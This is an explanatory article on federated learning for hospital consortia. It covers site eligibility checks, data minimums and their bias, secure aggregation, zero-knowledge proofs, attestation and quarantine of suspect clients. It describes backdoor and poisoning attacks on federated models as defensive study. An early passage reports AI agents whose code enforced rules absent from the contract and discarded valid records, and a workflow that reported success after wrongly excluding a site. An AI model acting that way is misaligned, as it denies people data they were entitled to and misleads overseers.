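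The check can also exclude sites whose data are suitable. Xu and colleagues repeated the preparation with two other sets of AI agents, and each missed 5 of the 32 eligible cases, which lowered recall to 27/32 = 0.84. Neither set admitted an ineligible site. One set used NVIDIA's Nemotron model, and all five of its misses happened because the agents failed to produce working code for sites that had suitable data. A hospital could therefore be left out of a study because an agent couldn't write the adapter for its data. Within each task, the two sets missed different sites, so a second attempt with another model might recover some of them, but the team didn't test this.

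If the local check is reliable, discovery can save work or lose an eligible site, but it can't improve the final list of sites. In one run of the glaucoma task without discovery, the system admitted the same ten sites and used 9.9% more tokens, the units of text that language models process. For a consortium of five hospitals, that saving hardly justifies the risk, and checking every hospital locally would be simpler.

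During development, discovery wrongly excluded an eligible site. The site kept 4,217 images in folders named "glaucoma" and "normal", inside a folder called "seg_dataset". The software interpreted "seg" as segmentation, the task of outlining structures, and left the diagnosis folders out of its summary. Based on that summary, an agent reasonably judged the site unsuitable for diagnosis, and the workflow reported success. The team recovered all 4,217 images after correcting the software.

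This was one of 19 development failures that Xu and colleagues analysed. They classed 15 mainly as faults of ownership or state integrity. An ownership fault occurs when part of the system makes a decision without the necessary evidence or authority, as with the folder name. In two other cases, AI-written code enforced rules that weren't in the contract and discarded 1,949 valid records. A state-integrity fault occurs when something changes or disappears between approval and use. In one case, the system lost part of an approved contract, and an agent revised its training code seven times to fix an error that wasn't in the code. The other four failures appeared only when the exact software ran.

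The team doesn't know how many runs the failures came from, so the 15 out of 19 isn't a failure rate. No second person checked the classification, and a different reader might classify some cases differently because several fit more than one class.

An excluded site can be admitted later if its evidence changes. If Elm's doctors went back to the patient notes and separated pneumonia from bronchitis, Elm could apply again under a new round of checks. Xu and colleagues haven't tested readmission to a study already under way.

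### Minimum size

Many federations also set minimums for the amount or quality of data, such as the 500 labelled X-rays in the earlier example. These minimums can exclude small hospitals, which often have the most to gain from joining. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated a federation of four hospitals and compared its model with the models that each hospital trained alone. A minimum of 200 patients would have excluded the two hospitals where accuracy rose most, which were the Swiss hospital with 98 patients (up 8.4 percentage points) and VA Long Beach with 160 (up 9.5 points). Accuracy rose by 3.8 points at Cleveland, the largest hospital with 242 patients.

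Zhang and colleagues likewise found that weak centres gained most among 25 blood-donation centres. The correlation between a centre's score when training alone and its gain from the federation was −0.74. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because a centre that scores badly by chance when training alone will tend to show a larger gain.

An excluded hospital may still use the finished model. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models with and without each hospital and tested them on that hospital's own patients. In the worst cases across many methods of combining updates, leaving a hospital out lowered accuracy on its patients by 34.4 points in a heart-disease federation and 42.0 points in one for skin images. The 34.4-point loss was at the Hungarian hospital, which held 35% of the training data, so large hospitals are also at risk. Under two of the methods,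 however, the other centres in the skin-image federation lost almost nothing by leaving, because one centre with 53.4% of the data determined the whole model.

Requiring a minimum amount of data from each site can still make sense. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, gave 100 simulated clients equal amounts of data and found that below a certain amount the model failed to learn properly. But *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) found that one large site with several small ones did better than equal-sized sites with the same total amount of data. The paper suggests that the large site produces a good model that the small sites can then refine. The right minimum probably depends on which other sites are in the federation. Neither study directly compared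 a mixed-size federation with and without its small sites.

### Minimum quality

Quality rules can reject data that are unusual but not bad. In one experiment by Tsai and colleagues, 90 clients had a balanced mix of ten image categories, and the other ten clients had images from only two, four or seven categories. Excluding those ten clients made training converge sooner but lowered accuracy. In another experiment, 80 clients had systematically wrong labels, and excluding them raised accuracy.

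Tsai and colleagues also score each client by testing its model on the server's own images. They acknowledge that this score can't distinguish a client with a narrow range of categories from one with wrong labels. A cutoff based on it could exclude Carrow, the honest chest clinic, along with a hospital that mislabels its X-rays. FedReady's local check would be fairer to Carrow because it examines what the labels mean, but it would also admit a hospital whose doctors often apply a well-documented code to the wrong patients.

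Rules that require complete records can remove a larger share of some patient groups than of others. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common filters, such as requiring a recorded address, a prescription or a year of observation, to about 12 million patient records from four sources. At Cedars-Sinai, a large Californian medical centre, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. With four million records there, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the count doesn't show how large the gaps were. One likely cause is that people with less access to health care have fewer entries in their records. These filters removed individual patients, but a rule that rejected whole hospitals for having too many incomplete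 records could have the same effect on a larger scale.

Image quality also varies between groups. *Retinograd-AI* describes a program of the same name that judges whether a retinal image is clear enough to use. The program accepted 80.2% of images from White patients and 67.7% from Asian and mixed patients. It accepted only 39.0% of images from patients under 15.

Whether a site meets a minimum for usable data can depend on how staff count. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, found 73.3% of 3,164 retinal images usable. The figure rose to 94.2% after the researchers left out people with certain eye conditions and then counted only people with at least one usable eye. With a 90% minimum, the site would pass only on the second count. In another screening programme, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*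 found 99.8% of 1,996 images usable, but the cameras and criteria were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Whether weighting can correct the bias

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that choosing clients by the size or quality of their data can carry bias from data collection into client selection. One possible remedy is to give more weight to the clients that were less likely to get in. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, writes a client's chance of contributing to a round as

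p = (chance of enrolling) × (chance of taking part once enrolled)

and divides each update by p. A client with a one-in-four chance then counts four times as much as one that was certain to take part.

Suppose a model will serve 80 large hospitals and 20 small ones. For one parameter, each large hospital would propose a change of 0.10 and each small one 0.50, so the average across all 100 is 0.18. Half of the large hospitals and a quarter of the small ones enrol, and all of those take part. The plain average of the 40 large and 5 small hospitals is 0.144. Morishita's weights restore the correct value:

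(40 × 2 × 0.10 + 5 × 4 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.18

If a minimum-size rule excludes every small hospital, the average is 0.10, and no weighting of the 40 large hospitals can change it. The method needs every relevant type of client to have some chance of inclusion. It also assumes that the small hospitals that enrol resemble those that don't, and that the coordinator can estimate the chances of inclusion well. Even then, each small hospital represents four, so an error at one of them has a larger effect. Morishita tested the method only on synthetic data. In those tests, correcting for who took part in each round but not for who had enrolled left a lasting error.

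A consortium can reduce the harm by admitting some small hospitals and by counting the patients in each group before and after it applies a rule, as Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend. It can also admit a hospital below the minimum as an observer and use its test results to see how well the model works for patients the rule left out of training. Elm couldn't supply such results for pneumonia, because its records can't show whether a prediction is correct.

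## Proving that an update obeys the rules

Elm's problem was in its records, and a local check could find it before training began. Once a hospital is training, the coordinator can judge it by little except its updates. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points to attacks that reconstructed clients' training data from the updates they sent, so a consortium may want to hide each hospital's update even from the university that runs the coordinator. But hiding the updates makes it impossible to work out who sent a damaging one.

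Cryptography partly solves this problem by letting a hospital prove a specific fact about its update or data without revealing the rest. How much this helps depends on which fact the consortium asks it to prove.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation usually relies on masks, which are random numbers that each client adds to its update. The clients agree on masks that cancel out, so the coordinator learns only the sum.

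Suppose the hospitals' updates to one parameter are 2 from Ashby, 5 from Brook and 90 from Carrow. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 30 for Ashby and Brook, 12 for Ashby and Carrow, and 45 for Brook and Carrow. One hospital in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 2 | +30 +12 | 44 |
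| Brook | 5 | −30 +45 | 20 |
| Carrow | 90 | −12 −45 | 33 |
| Total | 97 | 0 | 97 |

The university adds up the messages and gets 97, the correct total, but it can't tell who sent the 90. Carrow's message isn't even the largest. With different masks, updates of 90 from Ashby, 5 from Brook and 2 from Carrow would produce the same three messages. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the update's size.

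The masks cancel only if every message arrives. If Carrow's connection fails, the university gets 44 + 20 = 64 instead of 7, because Carrow's masks are missing. The clients therefore share enough information in advance to reconstruct the masks of a client that drops out. This creates a new risk, since a dishonest coordinator could claim that Carrow had dropped out, collect its masks and use them to read a message that had in fact arrived. To prevent this, each client adds one more mask of its own, and the others help to remove it only for clients that stayed in the round. *Armadillo* (2025), a paper on a related protocol, gives the full message from client i as

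yᵢ = xᵢ + (masks shared with higher-numbered neighbours) − (masks shared with lower-numbered neighbours) + (client i's own mask)

where xᵢ is the update. In a large federation, each client shares masks with only a few neighbours, because agreeing on a secret with every other phone would take too long.

A group of three hospitals gives each one little privacy. If Ashby and Brook share their updates, which add up to 7, they can subtract 7 from the total of 97 and learn that Carrow's update is 90.

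If the model gets worse after this round, the university doesn't know which hospital to quarantine. It could repeat the round without Carrow and get a total of 7, but the difference between the two totals would reveal Carrow's update, which the masks were meant to hide. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* lists poisoned and low-quality updates among the problems that secure aggregation doesn't solve. The guide recommends monitoring update statistics to guard against them, but a coordinator that sees only the total has no statistics for individual hospitals.

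### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope that a hospital hands over before anyone needs to read it. To commit to a value v, the hospital picks a random number r and publishes

c = Com(v, r)

where Com is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. To open the commitment later, the hospital reveals v and r, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment is hiding if c gives away nothing about v. It is binding if the hospital can't find a different value that produces the same c. Without the random number, the university could compute the commitment for every value from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

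A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Ann tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. When she is right every time, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

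This exchange would convince only Ben, because an onlooker might suspect that he and the prover had rehearsed it. A federation needs a proof that anyone can check later. The software therefore replaces Ben's choices with numbers calculated from the prover's earlier messages, using a function whose output the prover can't predict or control. The resulting file is called a non-interactive proof, because checking it requires no conversation with the prover.

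To prove something about a model, the software first has to write the calculation as a list of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. A longer circuit generally takes longer to prove, so federations have a reason to choose simple rules.

### Proving that a model fits the hospital's data

PoCoFL, by George and colleagues at KU Leuven, combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Its simplest rule limits the model's loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. The consortium sets a limit, τ, and after local training each hospital's model must have a loss of at most τ on that hospital's own data.

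With this rule, a round works as follows for Brook:

1. Brook trains the shared model θ on its dataset D and gets an update u. Its local model is now θ + u.
2. Brook commits to D and u. It publishes the commitments, the update and the number of records n, but keeps the records secret.
3. Brook proves that the committed dataset contains n records and that Loss(θ + u, D) ≤ τ.
4. The university makes its usual checks on the sender, round and starting model, and also rejects a second message from Brook. It then checks the proof, and discards the update if anything fails.
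5. The university averages the accepted updates, weighted by n, and adds the result to θ. It then proves that it counted every recorded update exactly once and with the correct weight.

An auditor who has the round's public messages can repeat every check without seeing any patient records. If the university used equal weights by mistake, as in the earlier example, its proof would fail. The rule also makes it harder to exaggerate the amount of data. Carrow couldn't claim 10,000 X-rays while committing to 1,000, but it could commit to ten copies of each, because the rule doesn't check for duplicates.

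This rule keeps the data private but not the update, which Brook publishes. Publishing the updates avoids the conflict with secure aggregation, but gives up the protection that secure aggregation provides. It also makes the university's own proof almost unnecessary, since an auditor could recalculate the average from the public updates and counts.

The rule allows Brook to produce its update by any method, as long as the resulting model fits the committed data. George and colleagues chose this deliberately. Other systems prove every step of training, but this requires extra computation from the client for each step.

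Testing each model on the hospital's own data is fairer to unusual hospitals than testing it on a common set. A model adapted to Carrow's patients might do badly on Ashby's but well on Carrow's. Carrow could still fail if every hospital had to meet the same limit and Carrow's cases were harder to diagnose, for example because it treats many patients at an early stage of the disease.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions. Someone has to generate the proof system's public parameters honestly and delete the secret values used to make them, since anyone who kept those values might be able to forge proofs. George and colleagues also assume that dishonest clients don't collude with the coordinator. The coordinator's proof covers only the updates it recorded, so it doesn't show whether an update went missing before being recorded.

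### What the accuracy experiment measured

George and colleagues tested whether enforcing the loss rule protects a model from bad updates. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and simulated 100 clients over 100 rounds. Each client had 600 images and trained on six new ones per round. In two of the rounds, 20% of the clients replaced their trained model with one that answered "0" for every image.

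After 100 rounds, the shared model classified 49.4% of digits correctly with the rule and 33.1% without it. These are averages over five pairs of runs. Without the rule, accuracy fell repeatedly and recovered more slowly.

Both figures are low for MNIST, where guessing would get about 10% of digits right and a simple linear classifier gets roughly 90%. The clients used each image only once, which may explain part of the gap, and the team wasn't trying to maximise accuracy. The result still shows that excluding very bad updates helped a weak model, but not how much the rule would help a model good enough to use.

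The runs also generated no proofs. The software checked the loss limit directly and discarded updates that failed, so the experiment tested the rule, not the cryptography. The team chose the limit through repeated experiments, but a real consortium would have to set it before seeing an attack, and might make it too loose to stop the attack or so strict that it excluded honest hospitals.

The attack was also easy for this rule to catch. A model that always answers "0" has a high loss on a normal mix of digits, and the attackers in the experiment kept their genuine data. A real attacker could instead commit to 600 images all labelled "0". The useless model would then have almost no loss on the committed data, and the proof would be valid.

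The experiment also did not compare the rule with a simpler defence. Because the updates are public under this rule, a coordinator with a few hundred test digits of its own could have tested each model and found the ones that always answered "0". PoCoFL's check has the advantage that the coordinator needs no test data and outsiders can verify the decision.

### What the proofs cost

In a separate test with five clients and five rounds, George and colleagues timed the loss rule and two more demanding rules on a rented server with 32 virtual processors.

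One of these limits forgetting, for a federation that keeps teaching its model new tasks. A model that has learned to detect pneumonia may get worse at it while it learns to detect tuberculosis. The rule calculates a penalty

E = (λ/2) × [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁ʳᵉᶠ)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂ʳᵉᶠ)² + …]

and requires it to stay below a limit. Here θ₁ is the new value of the first parameter, θ₁ʳᵉᶠ is its value in the client's last accepted model, F₁ measures how important the parameter was to that model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take λ = 2 and suppose a hospital moves two parameters by 0.2 each. If their importance is 10 and 0.1, they add 0.4 and 0.004 to the penalty. A limit on the size of the update would treat the two changes alike.

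The other rule is for federations in which each hospital also keeps a private version of the model, adapted to its own patients. The hospital proves that it derived its shared update from that private model using the agreed method.

| Rule | Client makes a proof | Anyone checks a client's proof | Coordinator makes its proof | Images in each client proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss limit | 80 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 121 seconds | 4 |
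| Limit on forgetting | 542 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 569 seconds | 4 |
| Personalised models | 640 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 524 seconds | 2 |

An auditor can check a proof in less than four seconds, but the hospitals and the coordinator do most of the computation. An extra 80 seconds hardly matters when a round takes an hour, and even 11 minutes might be acceptable.

However, these times are for proofs about two or four images of 28 by 28 pixels, and Ashby has 6,000 X-rays. If the time grew in proportion to the number of images, a loss proof for all of them would take about 33 hours each round. This estimate is crude. It could be too high because part of the time probably doesn't depend on the number of images, or too low because X-rays are much larger than MNIST digits and usually need larger models.

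Ashby could instead prove its loss on a random sample of its X-rays. The random selection would have to come from outside Ashby, and only after Ashby had committed to the full dataset. Otherwise, Ashby could choose the cases its model already gets right.

### Size limits on hidden updates

Other systems keep secure aggregation and have each client prove that its hidden update isn't too large. If the limit in the earlier example were 10, Carrow couldn't produce a valid proof for its update of 90. The university would learn that Carrow's update had failed the check, but not the update's value. This restores some accountability because the university can trace the failure to a particular hospital.

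In RoFL, each client commits to its update and attaches a proof that the update is within the limit. The server can add the commitments together to get a commitment to the sum of the updates. If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client as corrupt. The server also has to check that the masks cancel. Without this check, Carrow could prove that its update was small and then add 1,000 to its mask, which would change the total by 1,000.

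Lycklama and colleagues tested how well limits on update size stop backdoors. A backdoor makes a model give wrong answers for certain inputs while it works normally on others. In one test, the attacker wanted a model to read the digit 7 as 1. The attacker controlled one of the 30 clients in a single round and planted the backdoor by multiplying that client's update by 30. A suitable size limit prevented this because the attacker's update could no longer outweigh the other clients' updates.

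The limits worked less well against backdoors for rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues repeated the test with the European 7, which has a bar through it and was uncommon in the other clients' data. When the attacker took part in every round and kept its updates small, the model misread half of these digits after 75 rounds. In a second task, a similar attack on photographs of one airline's planes took 500 rounds to reach the same success rate. The success rate of attacks on common inputs stayed below 10% in both tasks. Honest clients had few examples of the rare inputs, so their updates did little to correct the error.

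Lycklama and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely in practice, because a coordinator picks phones at random from a huge pool and an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the phones to take part often enough. This argument is reasonable for phones but doesn't apply to three hospitals that take part in every round, where a single compromised hospital could attack as often as it needed to. The rare inputs could also be the ones that matter most in medicine, such as X-rays from patients with an uncommon disease.

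Choosing the limit is also hard. Updates usually shrink as training progresses, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues got good results with a limit of 1.5 times the median size of the clients' updates. The median of 2, 5 and 90 is 5, which gives a limit of 7.5. Carrow would have to shrink its update to a twelfth of the original size to take part, even if it were an honest chest clinic with unusual patients.

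Like RoFL, ACORN lets the server check that an update is within a limit without seeing the update. This is intended to protect against clients with disproportionate influence. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports that a client could process an update of 250,000 numbers in under 80 seconds. Models for X-rays often have millions of parameters, so their updates would take longer. *Armadillo* explains that in the basic version of ACORN, the server can detect a cheating client but may be unable to complete the round. Carrow could then stop the training altogether by sending an invalid update every time.

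*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) removes invalid updates and continues with the others. A federation can use any check, not just a size limit, that can be written as a circuit with public parameters. Each client splits its update and proof into pieces and gives one piece to every other client. A small group of clients can't reconstruct the update from its pieces, but the clients can check the proof together under the server's supervision. In a test on MNIST with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round and matched the accuracy of training without an attack.

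Because EIFFeL's clients check one another, most of them have to be honest. Its error correction tolerates cheating by somewhat less than a third of the clients, so a consortium of three hospitals couldn't tolerate even one cheater.

EIFFeL also assumes every honest client's update passes the check. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by noting that a client can test its own update against the public rule first, and has no reason to take part if the update fails. An honest chest clinic whose update was too large to pass would therefore drop out before anyone could ask why it was so large.

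### Trust in the coordinator

RoFL and EIFFeL protect the hospitals' privacy even if the coordinator is malicious, but both rely on the coordinator to apply the rules correctly. A dishonest coordinator could accept an update whose proof had failed, and the hospitals might never find out. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a coordinator has no reason to do this because it wants a good model. That makes sense for a company training its own model, but a university acting as coordinator might favour a partner hospital or make a mistake.

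Some systems divide the coordinator's power. In one version of PoCoFL, hospitals encrypt their updates and three servers share the key, so they can read an update only if all three cooperate. Each hospital proves that its encrypted update is within a size limit, which took about 2.5 seconds in George and colleagues' test. The servers prove that they decrypted the total correctly. The prototype relied on one trusted party to generate the key and distribute the shares. A real consortium would need to choose that party or replace it.

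A consortium can also let the coordinator see the updates and hide them only from outsiders. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) takes this approach. The coordinator reads and compares the updates so it can leave out suspicious ones. It then proves to the clients and the public that it followed the agreed procedure for the final set of submissions. The hospitals can rely on this proof for the arithmetic, but they still have to trust the coordinator with their updates.

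### Attested training

Hardware attestation, which the consortium could already use to check what software a machine is running, can also provide evidence about training. Carrow would run an approved training program in a protected part of its processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The chip would then sign a statement that this program started from the current model, used data with a particular digest and produced this update. The signed statement covers the step PoCoFL's loss rule omits, and the hospital doesn't have to turn the whole training process into a circuit.

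*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) links attested training and aggregation tasks so that others can verify the whole sequence. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) focuses on the server and combines protected hardware with secure aggregation and client auditing.

The consortium then has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and the service that confirms which chips are genuine. That trust is harder to justify when the hospital under suspicion owns the machine, because its staff can open the case. If they found a flaw that let them extract the chip's signing key, they could sign false statements about any update. Cryptographic proofs don't depend on who owns the machine. George and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

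Attestation would stop Carrow from editing its update after training, including multiplying it by 30. But, as with phones, it wouldn't check the data, so Carrow could still relabel its X-rays before training. Lycklama and colleagues' results suggest this gap is serious. In their tests of attacks on rare inputs, with a limit on update size, attackers who only changed their training data did at least half as well as attackers who could send any update.

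### Genuine data and sensible rules

A proof about committed data doesn't show that the data are genuine. George and colleagues state this limit, which affects honest hospitals too. If the local checks had missed the problem with Elm's labels, a model could have fit those labels with a low loss, and Elm's proof would have been valid.

George and colleagues suggest that hospitals register a commitment to their dataset when they join, so that all later proofs refer to the same data. Carrow then couldn't invent a new dataset in round 12 to suit a harmful update, but it could still register false data at the start. Registration would help more if it came straight after an inspection. An inspector who had compared a sample of Elm's labels with the patient notes could record the commitment to that dataset, so later proofs would refer to data that a person had partly checked. The hospital would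 need a new inspection whenever it added patients.

A hospital can also do harm while satisfying the rule with genuine data. It could train a model that works well on its real X-rays but contains a backdoor for some rare type of image. The loss on the committed data would stay low because none of those X-rays would trigger the backdoor.

Finally, a valid proof doesn't show that the rule was a good choice. In George and colleagues' other experiments, which used the same kind of attack as before, each rule improved one result and worsened another. The limit on forgetting raised the final model's accuracy on the first of four tasks from 18.8% to 32.9%, but lowered accuracy on the newest task from 28.5% to 21.4%. The rule for personalised models raised the average accuracy of the clients' private models from 83.7% to 90.5%, but lowered the shared model's accuracy from 55.7% to 36.9%. That may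 suit hospitals that use only their own versions, but a consortium that wanted to give the shared model to hospitals outside the federation would have been better off without the rule.

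## How a client is quarantined

Carrow can satisfy every rule in the consortium's proofs and still send updates that damage the model. If the university can see individual updates, it can compare them, track each hospital's behavior over several rounds and limit the influence of any hospital whose updates look harmful. How much it should limit that influence depends on the evidence it has.

| Response | What happens to Carrow's updates | Evidence it requires |
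|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | Extreme values lose influence, whoever sent them | The current round's updates, most of them honest |
| Down-weighting | They count for less | A score that casts doubt on Carrow in particular |
| Quarantine | They count for nothing until Carrow returns | A failed check, or doubts that persist over several rounds |
| Expulsion | Carrow leaves the federation for good | An investigation that rules out honest explanations |

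Quarantine applies to a client for a period of time. Discarding a single bad update is milder, because the client's next update gets a fresh check. Islam et al. (2025), in *FairEquityFL*, describe a system for networked vehicles that temporarily suspends clients whose results cross a set threshold. They acknowledge that suspension makes the chance to take part less equal, but accept this for the sake of a more reliable model.

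Expulsion needs much stronger evidence. *TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage audit. In each round, the server first runs a test that takes little compute on some of the clients' models and updates its estimate of the probability that each client is malicious. When a probability passes a threshold, the server halts training. The suspects must then upload the parameters from their training and reproduce it step by step, and only those that fail are expelled. The second stage is meant to prevent an honest client from being expelled because of a probability alone. In the pneumonia study, an inspector would probably have to rerun the training inside Carrow, because it uses patients' X-rays. A rerun, like attested training, wouldn't check the labels.

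### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the weighted average with a calculation that a few extreme updates can't move far. The simplest version takes the median of each parameter. The hospitals' values of 0.60, 0.40 and 1.00 have a median of 0.60, which wouldn't change if Carrow sent 100 instead of 1.00. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, another common method, compares whole updates and selects the one closest to its neighbours.

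None of these methods identifies a client as being at fault. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they might use Carrow's value for one parameter and discard it for the next. Krum selects one hospital's update, but this is not evidence against the other two. *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* points out that it is hard to trace why such a method left out a particular client. If Carrow were an honest clinic whose values were always the highest, the median would limit its influence in every round, and Carrow would have no decision to appeal.

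These methods also need an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) explains that a malicious majority can define what the server treats as normal. If Brook and Carrow both sent 1.00, the median would be 1.00. Even a minority can do harm by keeping its values within the normal range. Shome and Eiers compared their method with six others on 18 combinations of attack and dataset (six attacks, three datasets). Theirs was the most accurate in 7 of them, so no method was best in every combination.

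### Down-weighting and rejection compared

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) tested several of these responses on the same attack. The simulation had 50 clients that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with ten taking part in each of 100 rounds. Ten of the 50 were attackers that labelled every digit as the next one up, so a 3 became a 4.

The coordinator measured how much each update changed the model's accuracy on 1,000 labelled images of its own, and compared that change with the round's median. One method used only this score to weight the updates. Another combined it with the client's past conduct, its recent participation and the size and direction of its update. A third, labelled "screening" in the table, also rejected updates that scored far below the others or differed too much in size or direction, then took a trimmed mean of the rest.

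| Method | Accuracy, moderately different data | Accuracy, very different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% |
| Weights from the current round's score | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Weights from trust built up over time | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Trust weights plus screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |

Down-weighting was enough to protect accuracy here. Screening rejected 95.8% of malicious updates and 9.7% of honest ones when clients' data differed moderately. When the data differed a lot, it rejected 88.6% of malicious updates and 23.1% of honest ones, which may be why its accuracy was slightly lower.

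The trimmed mean did poorly, but it might have done better with a larger trim. It dropped only the highest and lowest of ten values, while an average round contained two attackers, so if both pushed in the same direction, one attacker's value would remain in the average. The results for plain averaging varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the moderately different data.

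Down-weighting protects less well against a backdoor, which needs little influence to work. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust, a method in which the server trains an update on its own trusted data and scores each client by how closely the client's update points in the same direction. Honest clients had mean trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. All ten clients had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Most of the attackers' data were clean (80% in the backdoor test), which made their updates look largely honest. The poisoned part still entered the model at a reduced weight, and the backdoor's success rate fell only modestly.

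### How GAFL checks the evidence

Governance-Aware Federated Learning (GAFL) uses both down-weighting and quarantine. Janardhan, Karthick and colleagues built it at Infosys, an Indian technology company, and tested it on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2026).

Each client sends its update with a signed bundle of evidence. The bundle contains the client's name, the round, the version of the policy it followed, a timestamp, a single-use number and a digest of the update. It also includes two scores the client calculated for its model, one for fairness and one for the consistency of its explanations.

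The signature shows who sent the bundle, and the digest ties it to one update. Without the digest, Carrow could train a harmless model, collect good scores for it and attach them to a harmful update. The timestamp and the single-use number stop Carrow from reusing old evidence.

A signature can't show that the scores are true, so a program called the verifier recalculates them on its own validation data. For fairness, it uses the demographic-parity difference, which is the gap between the shares of two groups that receive the favourable prediction. If a model predicts a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women, the difference D is 0.17 and the fairness score is

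F = 1 − D = 0.83

To score explanations, the verifier estimates how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to the model's predictions. It ranks the inputs and compares the ranking with the same client's previous one. An identical ranking scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores 0. The score measures how stable the ranking is, so a model that is wrong for the same reasons in every round can score 1.

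If a client's reported score differs from the verifier's by more than 0.0241, GAFL treats the evidence as false and quarantines the client. The trust calculation uses the verifier's scores, not the client's.

### The anomaly score

GAFL also measures how unusual each update is. It takes the median of all the updates, parameter by parameter, and calculates each client's distance d from that median update. It then compares the distance with the other clients' distances:

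u = (d − median distance) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between the clients' distances and the median distance. It measures spread and, unlike a standard deviation, hardly reacts to one extreme value. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. A tiny number added to the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero. Finally, GAFL converts u into a risk score between 0 and 1:

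A = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Take the one-parameter example, where the hospitals propose changes of +0.10 (Ashby), −0.10 (Brook) and +0.50 (Carrow). The median change is +0.10, so the distances are 0, 0.20 and 0.40. The median distance is 0.20 and the MAD is also 0.20. For Carrow,

u = (0.40 − 0.20) / (1.4826 × 0.20) = 0.67

and A is 0.66. GAFL flags an update at 0.9499 or above, so Carrow passes. But if Brook had proposed +0.08, the distances would be 0, 0.02 and 0.40, Carrow's u would be 12.8 and its A would be almost 1. Carrow's update is the same in both cases. GAFL flags it only when the other two hospitals agree closely.

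Janardhan and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of u in test rounds without attackers, so about 5% of honest updates in those rounds would have triggered it. They regard a high score as a sign that an update is unusual, not as proof of malice.

### Choosing between accepting, down-weighting and quarantine

GAFL quarantines a client immediately if its signature, digest, policy version or evidence fails a check. It also quarantines a client whose anomaly score reaches the threshold in two consecutive rounds. It down-weights a client for a single anomaly, a demographic-parity difference above 0.10 or an explanation score below 0.9592. GAFL accepts the remaining updates at a weight that depends on trust. If no client is eligible, the server keeps the old model and refers the round for review.

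A client that fails a check is quarantined for that round. The paper sets no minimum quarantine period, so a client that passes every check in the next round returns at once, with lower trust.

Trust starts at 0.5 for every client. In each round, GAFL combines the scores into a measure of the client's conduct, Q, and moves trust part of the way toward it:

Q = 0.35 × C + 0.25 × F + 0.15 × E + 0.25 × (1 − A)

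new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × Q

C is the policy compliance score and E is the explanation score. A failed mandatory check sets Q to zero, so a good fairness score can't make up for an invalid signature.

Suppose an ordinary good round has C = 1, F = 0.9, E = 1 and A = 0.5, the risk score of a client at the median distance. Q is then 0.85. After three such rounds, every hospital's trust has risen from 0.50 to 0.73. Carrow's software uses an outdated policy version in rounds 4 and 5, and Carrow then fixes it.

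| Round | Carrow's conduct | Ashby's trust | Carrow's trust | Carrow's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.100 |
| 4 | Wrong policy version | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 5 | Wrong policy version | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 6 | Good | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.067 |
| 7 | Good | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.078 |
| 8 | Good | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.085 |

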